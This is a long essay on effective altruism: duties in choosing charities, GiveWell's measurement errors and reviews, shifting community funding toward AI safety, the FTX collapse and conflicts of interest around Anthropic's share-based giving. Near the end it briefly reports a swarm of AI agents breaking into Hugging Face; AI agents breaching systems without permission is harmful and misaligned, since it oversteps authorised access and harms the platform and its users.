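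Another donor gives $1,000 to the library where they borrowed books as a child. They are fond of the library, but would be only slightly disappointed to give the money elsewhere. Pummer thinks such a small sacrifice makes little difference, and supports this with a variation on the trains. A rescuer can lose an arm to save one stranger, or lose an arm and get a mild sore throat to save a hundred. It still seems wrong to save the one. If the nets do far more good than the library's new books, the donor's disappointment at giving elsewhere is like the sore throat, and the gift to the library is wrong.

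This conclusion implies that much ordinary generosity is wrong, and Sinclair's objection is most persuasive here. The library's readers are not in danger, and the gift resembles the builder's afternoon more than a rescue. Costless Aid may not apply to the gift either. On its simplest reading, that principle compares one set of claims with another, and a gift of novels meets no claims. It would then be wrong to cure ten patients instead of fifty but permissible to buy novels, which can't be right if the patients' claims are what matters. Horton and Pummer could extend the principle to gifts that meet no claims, but that would make it more controversial.

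The donor's purpose also matters. Someone who has used a library for forty years may see a gift to it as paying their share, as a club member pays a subscription. The principle of giving where the money does the most good applies to money given to help others, and this gift is partly a payment for something the donor has received. The principle does apply if the donor has set aside $1,000 for charity and picked the library out of habit.

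### The hospice that nursed a parent

The third donor's mother died in a hospice where the nurses looked after her well, and the donor wants to give it $12,500. Switching to the nets would feel like a betrayal. Pummer accepts that a personal tie can sometimes justify choosing a charity that does slightly less good. But in the 2014 post, Pummer imagines a lifeguard who has worked for years at West Lake and feels committed to the people who swim there. The lifeguard can save either one of them or a hundred strangers in East Lake. Pummer finds it implausible that the lifeguard's attachment would make it permissible to save the one.

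A reader of the post objected that people may surely spend $200 on a bus ticket to visit an ailing grandmother, even if they expect not to enjoy the visit. What the visitor would sacrifice by skipping the trip doesn't seem to explain this, because the trip is the unpleasant option. The better explanation is that the grandmother has a special claim on her grandchild. Similarly, Pummer notes in a footnote that a person whose friend was killed by a drunk driver might have a reason to campaign against drunk driving that doesn't depend on their own desires or feelings.

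Gratitude could give the hospice donor this kind of reason, since the nurses did something for the donor's family and deserve thanks. But the hospice's future patients are strangers to the donor, just as the children in Nigeria are, so the donor's tie is to the nurses and perhaps to the place. The donor owes the nurses thanks, which a letter with $500 may express about as well as $12,500 would. Gratitude therefore justifies giving something to the hospice much more clearly than it justifies giving the full amount.

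### Duty, strong reason or permission

The main views support conclusions of different strength for a donor who has decided to give and is choosing between two charities, one of which does much more good:

| View | Conclusion if the donor has no tie to either charity | What could weaken or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pummer | A duty not to choose the worse charity | A substantial loss to the donor from switching |
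| Horton | A duty to choose the better charity, because the donor is willing to give | An adequate personal reason to favour the other charity |
| McMahan | A strong reason to choose the better charity, though choosing the other is not impermissible | A more demanding view of morality, which would make it a duty |
| Sinclair | At most a duty to meet people's claims | Doubt about whether those people have a claim on this donor |
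| Taurek | Permission to choose either, if they save different people | The better charity saving the same people and others as well |

The argument for measured giving needs only the premise that donors have a strong reason to give effectively, so it doesn't depend on Pummer being right that they have a duty to. Sinclair denies that people must do the most good by default, but someone can agree with Sinclair and still think that saving two children is a strong reason to choose the nets. Only Taurek's view directly threatens the premise, and few people accept that view once they consider large numbers.

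The condition "when it costs no more" limits the premise more than any of these objections do. A donor choosing between two charities for the same disease clearly meets it. A Boston donor who read about the four-year-old on a fact sheet last week nearly meets it, since they would forget the disappointment of switching by next month. A donor who has volunteered with sick children for twenty years would lose much more by switching, so the premise alone doesn't settle what that donor should do.

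### Separate budgets for feeling and effect

Donors don't have to send all their money to one place. *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately*, a 2009 blog post by Yudkowsky, the writer who used the phrase "effective altruist" in 2007, distinguishes the warm feelings that come from helping someone ("fuzzies") from units of good done ("utilons"). The act that feels best is rarely the one that achieves most, so a person who looks for both in a single donation will probably get less of each. Yudkowsky advised getting the feelings from small personal acts, such as holding a door open for someone, and choosing serious donations by their expected results.

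Pummer reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Because a donor can split their money, the sacrifice of abandoning a favourite charity may justify giving it a portion but not the whole amount. If the hospice donor gave $500 to the hospice and $12,000 to the nets, they would forgo saving about a tenth of a life, at GiveWell's average for nets. If they gave the hospice all $12,500, they would forgo saving more than two lives.

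Yudkowsky's description fits a donor who wants to feel generous better than one who gives out of gratitude. The hospice donor isn't giving to get a feeling, and wouldn't be satisfied by holding a door open for somebody else. Keeping two budgets also leaves open how large each should be. Someone could put 99 per cent of their donations into the budget for favourite causes, choose carefully with the rest, and claim to have followed the advice.

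Pummer's reasoning gives some guidance on how much to give the hospice. The first few hundred dollars express thanks that the donor would be sorry not to give. The next few hundred add less to the thanks, while each $500 moved to the nets still does about the same amount of good. At some point the donor would lose very little by moving the next $500, and is then in much the same position as the library donor.

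## What measurement misses and how far it can be trusted

Advising the hospice donor to move another $500 to the nets assumes that the estimate for nets is roughly right. The third premise of the argument for measured giving is that measurement identifies the differences between charities better than intuition does. Critics argue that trial results don't carry over to new places, that aid does political damage missing from the models, that evaluators neglect whatever they can't count, and that evaluators' estimates contain unnoticed mistakes.

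### Results from other times and places

A randomised trial shows what a programme did for the people who took part, but a donor wants to know what it will do for other people, often in another country and decades later. The extent to which a result holds elsewhere is called its external validity. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argue that a trial can't establish this by itself, because applying the result elsewhere requires knowing why the programme worked and whether the same conditions exist there. The economist Eva Vivalt compared hundreds of evaluations of development programmes and found that the same type of programme often had very different effects in different studies.

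In trials, vitamin A supplements reduced the risk of death among children aged six months to five years by 19 per cent on average. But most of those trials took place thirty to forty years ago, when infectious diseases and vitamin A deficiency were more common, and a more recent large trial in India found a much smaller effect. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 27* (2026) puts the reduction at between 1 and 11 per cent in the places GiveWell models today. A funder who assumed 19 per cent everywhere would overestimate the benefit almost twofold where the effect is largest and nineteenfold where it is smallest.

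GiveWell reached the lower figures by studying which causes of death the supplements prevent, how often children receive a dose, and whether researchers had failed to publish disappointing trials. It also looks for places where the supplements should still do the most good, and estimates that its latest vitamin A grant is 25 times as cost-effective as its benchmark. The objection therefore defeats a crude use of trial results, but not an estimate that adjusts for changed conditions. Such an estimate depends on knowing those conditions, and GiveWell has sometimes relied on outdated surveys of vitamin A deficiency.

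Evaluators can also measure the effect again in the new place. Provinces of the Democratic Republic of the Congo hand out malaria nets at different times, so GiveWell compared children born soon after a campaign with children born just before one. In GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 29* (April 2026), researchers reported that the campaigns had reduced the risk of death by around a quarter. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* gives a reduction of 16 per cent in the year after a campaign, for rural areas with a lot of malaria.

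The smaller figure fits GiveWell's model, which implies that child deaths from all causes fall by at most about 14 per cent in such areas. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so it includes both no effect and an effect twice as large as the estimate. The evidence was stronger when GiveWell jointly tested all the groups born after a campaign. The check supports using the trial results in the Congo, but it couldn't have detected a moderate error in them.

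### Effects on governments

Some critics accept that bed nets save children but worry that giving them away may weaken the state. Lechterman (2020), in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, draws on Deaton and the philosopher Leif Wenar to argue that free health services from abroad reduce the pressure on governments to provide their own. A government that can leave malaria to foreign charities has less reason to build a tax system that could fund malaria control, and its citizens have less reason to hold it to account. Charities may also hire competent staff away from public agencies. The philosopher Larry Temkin has similar worries about aid.

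Lechterman points out that Paraguay eliminated malaria through government policy, and that local governments in one Japanese prefecture eradicated a parasitic disease that had afflicted it for four centuries. These successes show what a capable government can do, but they don't show that free nets stop such a government from developing. GiveWell's models also cover part of the problem, since their adjustment for other funders' reactions should account for any funder that spends less on nets because GiveWell pays for them. They don't account for lost political pressure. GiveWell admits in its public list of mistakes, last updated in November 2025, that it hasn't sufficiently examined how funding single treatments affects health systems as a whole.

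GiveWell's own grants contain evidence on both sides. In Tanzania, the charity Results for Development helped the government supply clinics with amoxicillin, an antibiotic for pneumonia. The share of health facilities stocking it rose from about 50 to 90 per cent, and by 2024 Tanzania was paying for all of it. In Nigeria, the charity Helen Keller Intl started giving out vitamin A in two states and left soon afterwards, because GiveWell's new estimates for those states were below its minimum. Following the estimates too closely led to sudden exits, which GiveWell thinks may have strained relations with the state governments. GiveWell also thinks the lack of a plan for handing over the work may have contributed to a later fall in coverage.

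Paying for the wish in Massachusetts carries no risk of weakening the Nigerian state, which is a reason to prefer it. But the political damage from two thousand nets would have to cause about two deaths to cancel their benefit, and there is much better evidence that nets prevent deaths than that they do harm on that scale.

### What evaluators can't count

A randomised trial needs many people or villages to compare, so it can't test a national law. Gabriel worries that evaluators used to this kind of evidence will overlook political campaigns and damage the reputation of campaigning charities by asking them for proof they can't supply. The neglected opportunities may be very large. Gabriel cites an estimate that trade protectionism costs people in the world's poorest countries around $100 billion a year, over two hundred times what GiveWell directed to programmes in 2025. Critics including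 Deaton, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein think effective altruists treat the symptoms of poverty and neglect its political causes.

Cost-effectiveness can also mislead about projects that evaluators do measure. In one of Gabriel's examples, a donor can pay contractors to build a village's water system or help the villagers build their own. The contractors' system works better when it opens, but the villagers may take better care of a system they built, and may learn skills they can use elsewhere. An evaluator who returned after five years could measure some of these benefits, but it would be much harder to put a number on the value of the villagers running their own affairs.

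In another example, a national HIV plan would save more lives by spending its whole budget on condoms than by spending a tenth of it on drugs for people who already have the virus. Gabriel replies that many people would rather live in a society where the sick can hope for treatment, even if fewer people stay healthy. This is a good reason for a government not to spend everything on condoms, but it matters less to a donor whose money adds to a budget that already pays for treatment.

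Lechterman argues that methods built on measurement work badly when donors fund political reform, because they favour superficial policy changes over deeper reforms, and that money from wealthy donors can drown out poorer citizens. Gabriel adds that campaigns such as the one against slavery succeeded partly because their members persevered when the odds turned against them. Someone who switches causes whenever the estimates change would have left such a campaign.

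GiveWell does fund some work with governments. Since 2019 it has recommended about $120 million for "technical assistance", which means helping governments run their own health programmes better. GiveWell (2026) reviewed five of these programmes and concluded, with a lot of uncertainty, that they had broadly met their goals. In Liberia, for example, the share of women tested for syphilis at antenatal clinics rose from 11 to 88 per cent. But for iron supplements in Indian schools, coverage rose by 34 percentage points according to the charity's surveys and by 17 according to the government's data.

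It was even harder to find out what would have happened without the grants, since the governments already wanted to expand these programmes. In Tanzania, researchers compared amoxicillin with medicines that the grant didn't cover. Clinics stocked more of both, but amoxicillin stocks rose faster, which suggests that the grant helped. GiveWell now plans to spend less time on detailed models of such grants and more on finding out whether a charity works well with the government. Gabriel and Lechterman are therefore right that measurement becomes less reliable as donors move from nets towards politics, although this doesn't make it less reliable for nets.

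### Checks on GiveWell's past estimates

In 2025 GiveWell began publishing formal reviews of its past grants. The results below come from its *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) and its webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026). The figure for chlorine users comes from its *Podcast Episode 25*.

| Grant | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cash incentives for vaccination, Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 deaths averted |
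| Vitamin A supplements, Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 deaths averted |
| Chlorine dispensers, East Africa and Malawi | 5 million users | 2 million users |
| Malaria nets, Congo | About a 25% fall in child deaths | About the same |
| Supply of amoxicillin, Tanzania | More clinics stock the drug | They do, but the grant's share of the credit is unclear |

The vaccination programme did better than expected mainly because enrolling a child cost about $20 instead of $40. Some of the saving was luck, since the Nigerian currency lost value. The vitamin A programme did worse because fewer Nigerian children were deficient than GiveWell had thought, and more of them were getting supplements anyway.

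The later figures are still estimates. GiveWell put new data into its models, but nobody counted the deaths. An error in both the old and new models would therefore not show up. The reviews can also contain mistakes. In July 2025 GiveWell announced that all its funding for the vaccination incentives would avert about 27,000 deaths. Less than two weeks later it found an error and raised the figure to about 45,000.

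GiveWell overestimated how many people used chlorine in one programme, and its first review corrected only part of the error. In January 2022 it recommended a grant of about $65 million to Evidence Action, a charity that installs chlorine dispensers at rural water points so people can disinfect the water they carry home. The charity's monitoring for 2023 found that 56 per cent of people used chlorine, close to the 55 per cent GiveWell had projected. Then an independent study in Kenya found much lower rates. GiveWell's *Lookback*, a review from September 2025, cut the estimated number of users by about 20 per cent and the programme's score from seven times the benchmark to five. GiveWell had no direct evidence of a problem in Uganda or Malawi, so it assumed a smaller overcount there than in Kenya. Independent surveys in those two countries later found a far larger overcount than it had assumed.

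GiveWell thinks several small errors combined. Evidence Action's own staff tested for chlorine by matching a water sample to a colour wheel, which depends on the light and on the tester's judgment. They may not have followed the rules for choosing households. Four errors that each inflate a count by a quarter make it almost two and a half times the true figure. GiveWell decided not to renew its funding in Uganda and Malawi. According to Evidence Action's *Following the Evidence Even When It's Hard*, the charity is leaving Malawi and keeping 55 per cent of its current reach in Uganda.

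People found other errors when GiveWell had them look for weaknesses in its models. GiveWell had assumed, from trials about thirty years old, that only 5 per cent of people in the Congo would get a net from another source. Newer evidence suggested 25 to 50 per cent for children under three, which could make the nets 15 to 30 per cent less cost-effective. GiveWell had also ignored the overlap between vitamin A and an antibiotic that campaigns plan to give in the same places, which could make its vitamin A estimates about 20 per cent too high. Some errors were underestimates. GiveWell's figures implied that the rotavirus vaccine prevented almost no deaths from diarrhoea in India, although a trial there had found that it reduced severe stomach infections by 54 per cent.

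GiveWell's researchers also attach probabilities to predictions about their grants, such as whether a charity will meet a target. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) compares 198 of these forecasts with what happened. The researchers' record was respectable, though they slightly overestimated the chances of likely events and slightly underestimated those of unlikely ones. For example, events they had thought 17 per cent likely on average happened 25 per cent of the time. However, most of the 660 forecasts they made between 2021 and 2023 had no result yet. One of these, about the cost-effectiveness of the chlorine dispensers, reached its deadline before GiveWell had updated its analysis.

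In August 2026 GiveWell described several newer checks. It is paying for blood tests in Burkina Faso to find out whether parents give their children the second and third doses of malaria medicine at home, instead of relying on the parents' reports. Its researchers also shadowed surveyors in Uganda and Nigeria, who worked long days under time pressure and so had reason to skip hard-to-reach houses. Charities tend to miss the same houses, so skipping them makes coverage look better than it is. GiveWell's survey guidelines now include GPS tracking and checks on a random sample of households. Staff also use an AI model to help find errors in spreadsheets, but GiveWell has had less success using AI to criticise its research.

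These checks are more than most donors could do, but GiveWell chooses which grants to review and does much of the reviewing itself. The surveys that exposed the chlorine error were valuable because people outside Evidence Action collected the data.

### From measured effect to expected value

A donor who wants to do the most good may have reason to choose a gift whose effects nobody can measure. Gabriel notes that, judged by expected value, campaigning for a large reform could be the best use of money even if it would probably fail, because success would help so many people.

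Imagine a campaign that needs $1 million to push for a law that would prevent 20,000 deaths. The law has no chance without the campaign and a 2 per cent chance with it. The Boston donor can put $12,500 into the campaign, which is an eightieth of its budget, and we can assume that this buys an eightieth of its chance of success. Using GiveWell's average cost per life saved for nets, the two gifts compare as follows:

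- Nets: $12,500 ÷ $5,500 = about 2.3 lives.
- Campaign: 20,000 × 0.02 ÷ 80 = 5 lives.

The campaign has more than twice the expected value of the nets. But the donor's contribution has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of getting the law passed, so it will almost certainly save nobody. If GiveWell's estimate is right, the nets have roughly a nine in ten chance of saving at least one child.

Donors should therefore choose the campaign if they judge effectiveness by expected value and the numbers are right, or the nets if they want the best measured results. The principle is to follow the evidence about what does the most good, but it doesn't settle how far an informed guess about politics counts as evidence.

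The result depends on the 2 per cent estimate. If the campaign's chance of success is below about 0.9 per cent, the nets are better. At 0.5 per cent, the donor's contribution would save only 1.25 lives in expectation. Past results would rarely be enough to tell 0.5 per cent from 2 per cent. If a hundred similar campaigns each had a 2 per cent chance of success, there would still be a 13 per cent chance that they all failed. A funder who compares many such campaigns is also likely to choose one whose chances are overestimated, because of the optimizer's curse.

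GiveWell faced a version of this choice with a $6 million grant for units that help governments improve health care. It reasoned that the grant would be worthwhile if it made a few million dollars of government spending 20 to 30 per cent more cost-effective. The forum post *Technical Support Units* objects that the evidence is thin and that high-level policy work always offers "an enticing carrot of huge potential cost effectiveness". GiveWell accepts the first point but doesn't think it rules out a grant. Both positions are reasonable, and a trial of nets can't settle the disagreement.

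The case against intuition is much weaker for political campaigns. Someone who gives a campaign a 2 per cent chance is mostly making a judgment about politics, and writing it as a number doesn't make it a measurement. Greene's point that gut reactions need trial and error to become reliable applies to this judgment too, so a campaigner who has seen many bills pass and fail may judge the odds better than an analyst with a spreadsheet.

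The calculation is still useful because it shows donors what they would have to believe for the campaign to match the nets. A donor guided only by feeling might find the campaign just as moving if the law would prevent 200 deaths, but it would then need a 91 per cent chance of success to match the nets. Some effective altruists have used expected value to justify work on causes whose results are even harder to measure. The evidence that measurement beats intuition in choosing health programmes doesn't necessarily apply to those causes.

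### Measurement compared with intuition

The premise requires only that measurement does better than the way people actually choose. In the worst case among the reviews, GiveWell overestimated the deaths a grant would avert by a factor of about five. If it overestimated the Nigerian nets as badly, the wish would have to do as much good as about 48 extra years of full health to match them, instead of 240. An error of that size would be serious, but it would still leave the best charities in poor countries about four times as effective as a mix of British ones, instead of 22 times.

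Intuitive donors have no comparable record, because they rarely predict what a gift will achieve or check afterwards. Experiments suggest that they respond to things like overheads and location, which would not have revealed the problem with the chlorine programme. Evidence Action installed as many dispensers as it had promised and spent slightly less than planned, and a photograph of a child drinking clean water would not have shown whether the programme had 2 million users or 5 million.

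This comparison is indirect, because GiveWell's reviews cover only its own grants and can't show how much good the same money would have done at the charities donors like best. Still, the estimates depend on death rates, costs and the number of people a programme reaches, which all affect how much good it does but mostly don't affect how donors feel. When independent surveys showed that far fewer people used the dispensers, GiveWell changed its estimate and stopped funding them. A donor who supported them out of sympathy would have had no reason to check how many people used them.

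Measurement is much less useful for choosing between programmes with similar scores. Alex Cohen, who leads the team that conducts many of the reviews, said in the webinar that the estimates were "pretty noisy". Cohen recalled that the vaccination incentives had scored close to GiveWell's minimum before it funded them, and they turned out to be about twice as cost-effective as it had estimated. The difference between a programme that scores eight times the benchmark and one that scores ten is well within the errors the reviews found. A donor who prefers the lower-scoring one because a relative works in vaccination probably loses very little by choosing it.

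## The community: organisations, money, norms and causes

GiveWell is the best known of more than seventy organisations that look for effective charities or raise money for them. Together they directed about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024, according to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026). Most have fewer than five full-time staff, and only nine have three or more people evaluating charities or making grants.

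### The largest funders

About half of the money came from Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune comes from Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre that studies philanthropy, that the couple chose to start a joint project with GiveWell instead of hiring staff for their own foundation. The project later became Coefficient. They always meant other donors to use its research, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, more than twice the 2024 total. That leaves around $800 million from Tuna and Moskovitz, about two-fifths of everything the community moved that year.

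GiveWell came second. Donors other than Coefficient gave it about $490 million, after several years at around $200 million. The American government's cuts to foreign aid that year may have prompted some of the gifts, though Moore is unsure how many. GiveWell made 25 grants, totalling $53 million, to meet urgent needs that the cuts created. Most of its grant money in 2025, $309 million by GiveWell's count, went to programmes outside its Top Charities list. Founders Pledge was third, with about $180 million.

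### Who takes part

About 86,000 people gave through these organisations in 2025. Moore treats the figure as a rough guide, because someone who gives through two organisations counts twice.

The Centre for Effective Altruism counts the people who use its programmes, and *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for 2025. About 58,000 people at least looked into effective altruism, which could mean reading three pages of a website. About 10,000 did something more sustained, such as finishing an online course or going to a regional conference. About 4,900 went further, mostly by attending EA Global, the main conference series. About 2,700 people who had recently used the programmes held jobs that the Centre considers high-impact, although it doesn't claim to have caused all those career choices. Each of these numbers grew by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025.

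The best data on the community's members comes from the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey. Only 2,078 people answered it, and nobody knows how well they represent the rest. Of these respondents, 69 per cent were men and 75 per cent were white. Their median age was 31, up from 25 in 2014. Seventy per cent leaned left politically and 4.5 per cent right.

Most members try to do good mainly in ways other than giving money. About 27 per cent named effective giving as their main approach, while 29 per cent worked full-time on a cause. Among the most engaged members, 17 per cent named giving and 42 per cent worked full-time on a cause.

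### How the money divides among causes

Moore's estimates for 2025 are rough, but they show how much the split depends on which funders one looks at. The last column gives the average split that members said they wanted in the 2024 survey, as reported in Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* The survey used slightly different categories, such as "longtermist" causes instead of catastrophic risks.

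| Cause | All funders | Coefficient Giving | All except Coefficient and GiveWell | Members' preferred split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and poverty | 50% | 35% | 40% | 37% |
| AI and other catastrophic risks | 30% | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 10% | 10% | 24% |
| Climate change | 5% | not listed | 20% | not listed |

Global health still gets the most funding, mainly because all of GiveWell's money goes to it. Animals get less than half the share that members would give them. Coefficient accounts for most of the spending on catastrophic risks, so its decisions largely determine how much the community spends on AI.

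Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) gives a more lopsided account of Coefficient's 2025 grants, with nearly $490 million out of $840 million for long-term risks and only about $150 million for global health. The first figure is close to Moore's, but the second is less than half of what Moore's estimate implies and is probably too low. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts its grants for people and farm animals at over $400 million, which fits Moore's shares. Jacobin used a public database of grants, and such databases often miss some.

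### The shift since 2015

In 2015 global health was the dominant cause in the community's surveys. Support for most causes rose until about 2020, but support for several, including climate change and nuclear security, has since fallen to its lowest level. Ballan reports that AI risk and animal welfare are the only two causes whose support has risen steadily since they were first included in the survey. By 2024 around 70 per cent of members rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, about the same share as for global health. The most engaged members favour AI risk and animal welfare more than other members do. Engagement predicts members' priorities far better than age, sex or any other personal characteristic.

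Spending on AI also began around 2015, when Coefficient's predecessor made its first grants in a field that hardly existed. One early recipient was a summer programme that students ran as a side project. It got $250,000 in 2019 and now trains about 100 AI safety researchers at a time. Coefficient's spending on technical AI safety research, which tries to make AI systems reliable and controllable, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Across the whole community, the share of funding that went to catastrophic risks rose from about 20 to 30 per cent in the same year. Because total funding also grew, the amount rose from roughly $240 million to $600 million.

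AI has received a larger share of a growing total of effective altruist funding, although some of the money might have gone to health if nobody had worried about AI. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a forum post that compiled several funders' grants, at first said roughly that AI had taken money from the poor, and that total funding had fallen since 2022. Readers supplied figures for funders and grants that the post had left out, and its author withdrew some of these conclusions. One reader calculated from the original data that between 2022 and 2024 funding fell by 9 per cent for global health, 13 per cent for long-term risks and 23 per cent for animals. In 2025, when spending on AI jumped, donations to GiveWell roughly doubled.

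The reasoning behind the shift is mostly about expected value, which can favour a long shot over a programme with measured results. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the early case for AI safety was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". Berger ran the global health side for years and doubted that AI was as important or tractable as colleagues thought. According to Coefficient Giving, Berger's view changed because AI kept improving faster than expected. That progress is evidence about the size of the problem, but much weaker evidence about which grants reduce it. Donors have few sources of advice on that question, since Founders Pledge is the only evaluator that assesses AI risk charities for the public in the way GiveWell assesses health charities.

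Jacobin argues that AI safety fails the community's own tests of tractability and neglectedness, because nobody has a reliable plan for making advanced AI safe and investors value Anthropic, an AI company that presents itself as safety-minded, at about $1.5 trillion. The first point is serious. The second confuses investment in AI with spending on safety, since a company's valuation reflects expected profits. A better argument for Jacobin's conclusion is that some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, so companies would pay for it anyway and donations would make little difference.

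Some members are uneasy too. The forum post *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Another post, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, proposes that members take on neglected problems that advanced AI may create, such as the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. It rejects the views that the movement should fade away or return to its classic causes.

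### What the community adds to the principle

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) describes its policy as "principles-first". It promotes a way of choosing causes and welcomes people who reach different answers, whereas a cause-first organisation would recruit people to work on AI safety, for example. *Stewardship*, CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026, recommits CEA to this policy and makes it responsible for growing the community, improving the community's reputation and finding more funders.

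Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, names four principles: impartiality, scope sensitivity, recognising trade-offs and a scout mindset. Scope sensitivity means caring more about a benefit when it reaches more people. Recognising trade-offs means accepting that money spent on one thing can't be spent on another. A scout mindset means trying to find out what is true instead of defending what one already believes. Members also share many habits not on this list.

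The principle for donors covers only some of the community's norms. In the table below, "requires" means a donor can't follow the principle without following the norm, and "permits" means the norm is one of several ways to follow the principle. The principle doesn't cover norms that concern something other than where to give.

| Norm | The principle | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scope sensitivity | Requires it | Ignoring numbers makes it impossible to find the option that does most good |
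| Recognising trade-offs | Requires it | Choosing one charity means passing over others |
| Impartiality | Requires it among people, but leaves animals open | A donor who considers only local charities leaves out better options |
| Scout mindset | Requires it in choosing a charity | The evidence may count against a favourite |
| Betting on unlikely but very large benefits | Permits it | Donors can disagree about how far an informed guess counts as evidence |
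| Favouring problems that are large, neglected and tractable | Permits it | This is a shortcut for finding good options, and results matter more |
| Pledging a tenth of one's income | Silent | The principle doesn't say how much to give |
| Choosing a career for its impact | Silent | The principle is about donations |
| Honesty and cooperation | Mostly silent | The principle rules out violating rights to raise or spend money, but asks for no further virtues |
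| Using the forum and going to conferences | Silent | A donor can read GiveWell's research at home |
| Avoiding meat | Silent | Diet is not a gift, though nearly half the survey's respondents were vegan or vegetarian |
| The principles-first policy | Silent | It is about how to run a movement |

Some of the community's unspoken norms help people follow the principle. Members discuss their giving publicly on the forum, which gives others a chance to correct their choices. *Historical EA funding data* is a good example of this. About 11,400 people logged in to the forum in 2025, but only about 1,800 of them read it regularly and wrote something.

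Other norms affect what people do with their lives. 80,000 Hours used to emphasise "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Fifteen per cent of members in the 2024 survey gave this as their main career strategy. The strategy's most famous practitioner was Sam Bankman-Fried.

### The collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried was a student in 2012 when MacAskill, over lunch, suggested earning to give. He went into finance, then founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and later FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. By early 2022 he was one of the world's richest people under thirty and said he would give nearly all of his wealth away. The FTX Future Fund, which opened that February with MacAskill as an adviser, had committed about $160 million by September, much of it for work on AI and pandemics.

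FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. About $8 billion of its customers' money was missing, because Bankman-Fried had let Alameda spend it on investments, loans and donations. A jury found him guilty of fraud a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, as Pollard (2026) recalls in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

The Future Fund's staff resigned in the week of the bankruptcy, saying that they might be unable to honour many of the grants. MacAskill and other leaders condemned the fraud and pointed to earlier writings where they had said that good ends don't justify it. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several sister projects, agreed to repay about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. A law firm it commissioned to investigate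 found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the fraud. But several early colleagues had left Alameda in 2018 after falling out with Bankman-Fried, and some of them had taken their concerns about his character to leaders of the movement.

*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) reports that members' trust in the community's institutions declined after the collapse. Participation in most of the Centre's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024. The head of one animal charity told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, but the community still gets about half of its money through Coefficient.

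Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty to fraud, recently took an administrative job at Manifund, a fundraising platform for effective altruist projects. Jacobin reports "considerable uproar" over the appointment.

### Money from Anthropic's shareholders

The community may soon depend on another technology company's shares. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, sets out four sums that its shares could bring to charity:

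| Source | Approximate value | Share price used | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public benefit fund that the company owns | $74 billion | $87.64 | The company has announced no timetable for spending it |
| Shares that employees have pledged | $23 billion | $95 | Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| The company's match of those pledges | $53 billion | $95 | Donor-advised funds don't have to pay out each year |
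| The seven founders' pledge of 80 per cent of their shares | $112 billion | $83 | The pledge is not legally binding |

At $87.64 a share, the price four days after trading began, the first three sums come to about $144 billion. If a tenth of that reached the community's charities over ten years, it would add about $1.4 billion a year to the $2 billion they received in 2025.

Nobody knows whether that much will. Moore writes that many of the new donors belonged to the movement before they were rich. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed Giving What We Can's pledge as a student. But eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that he now denies any link to effective altruism. Anthropic's own early gifts also look like ordinary local philanthropy. The company has pledged $50 million to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the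 first recipients included a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme.

Charities are preparing anyway. Coefficient expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, and in July it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. GiveDirectly has found investment to supply many more of the mobile phones that poor households need to receive its cash.

### The conflict of interest

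Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Coefficient funds many of the groups that study the dangers of AI. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. This removes the private gain but not the whole conflict of interest. If the nonprofit supports the same causes as the couple, those causes still have more money when Anthropic's shares rise.

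Conflicts of interest are easiest to see in the groups that check AI companies' work. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Redwood had received $36 million the previous November from Coefficient, so its largest known backers had been investors in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Nothing suggests that this affected Redwood's analysis, but readers would want to know it. Groups that take donations from Anthropic's employees will face the same question about their independence whenever they assess Anthropic or support a law that could lower its share price.

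Coefficient also competes for staff with AI companies, where people working on safety can earn millions of dollars a year. The training programme it has supported since 2019 reports that over 80 per cent of its former students work full-time in AI safety, some of them at the largest AI companies. Berger, who discloses that a spouse works for the programme, told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

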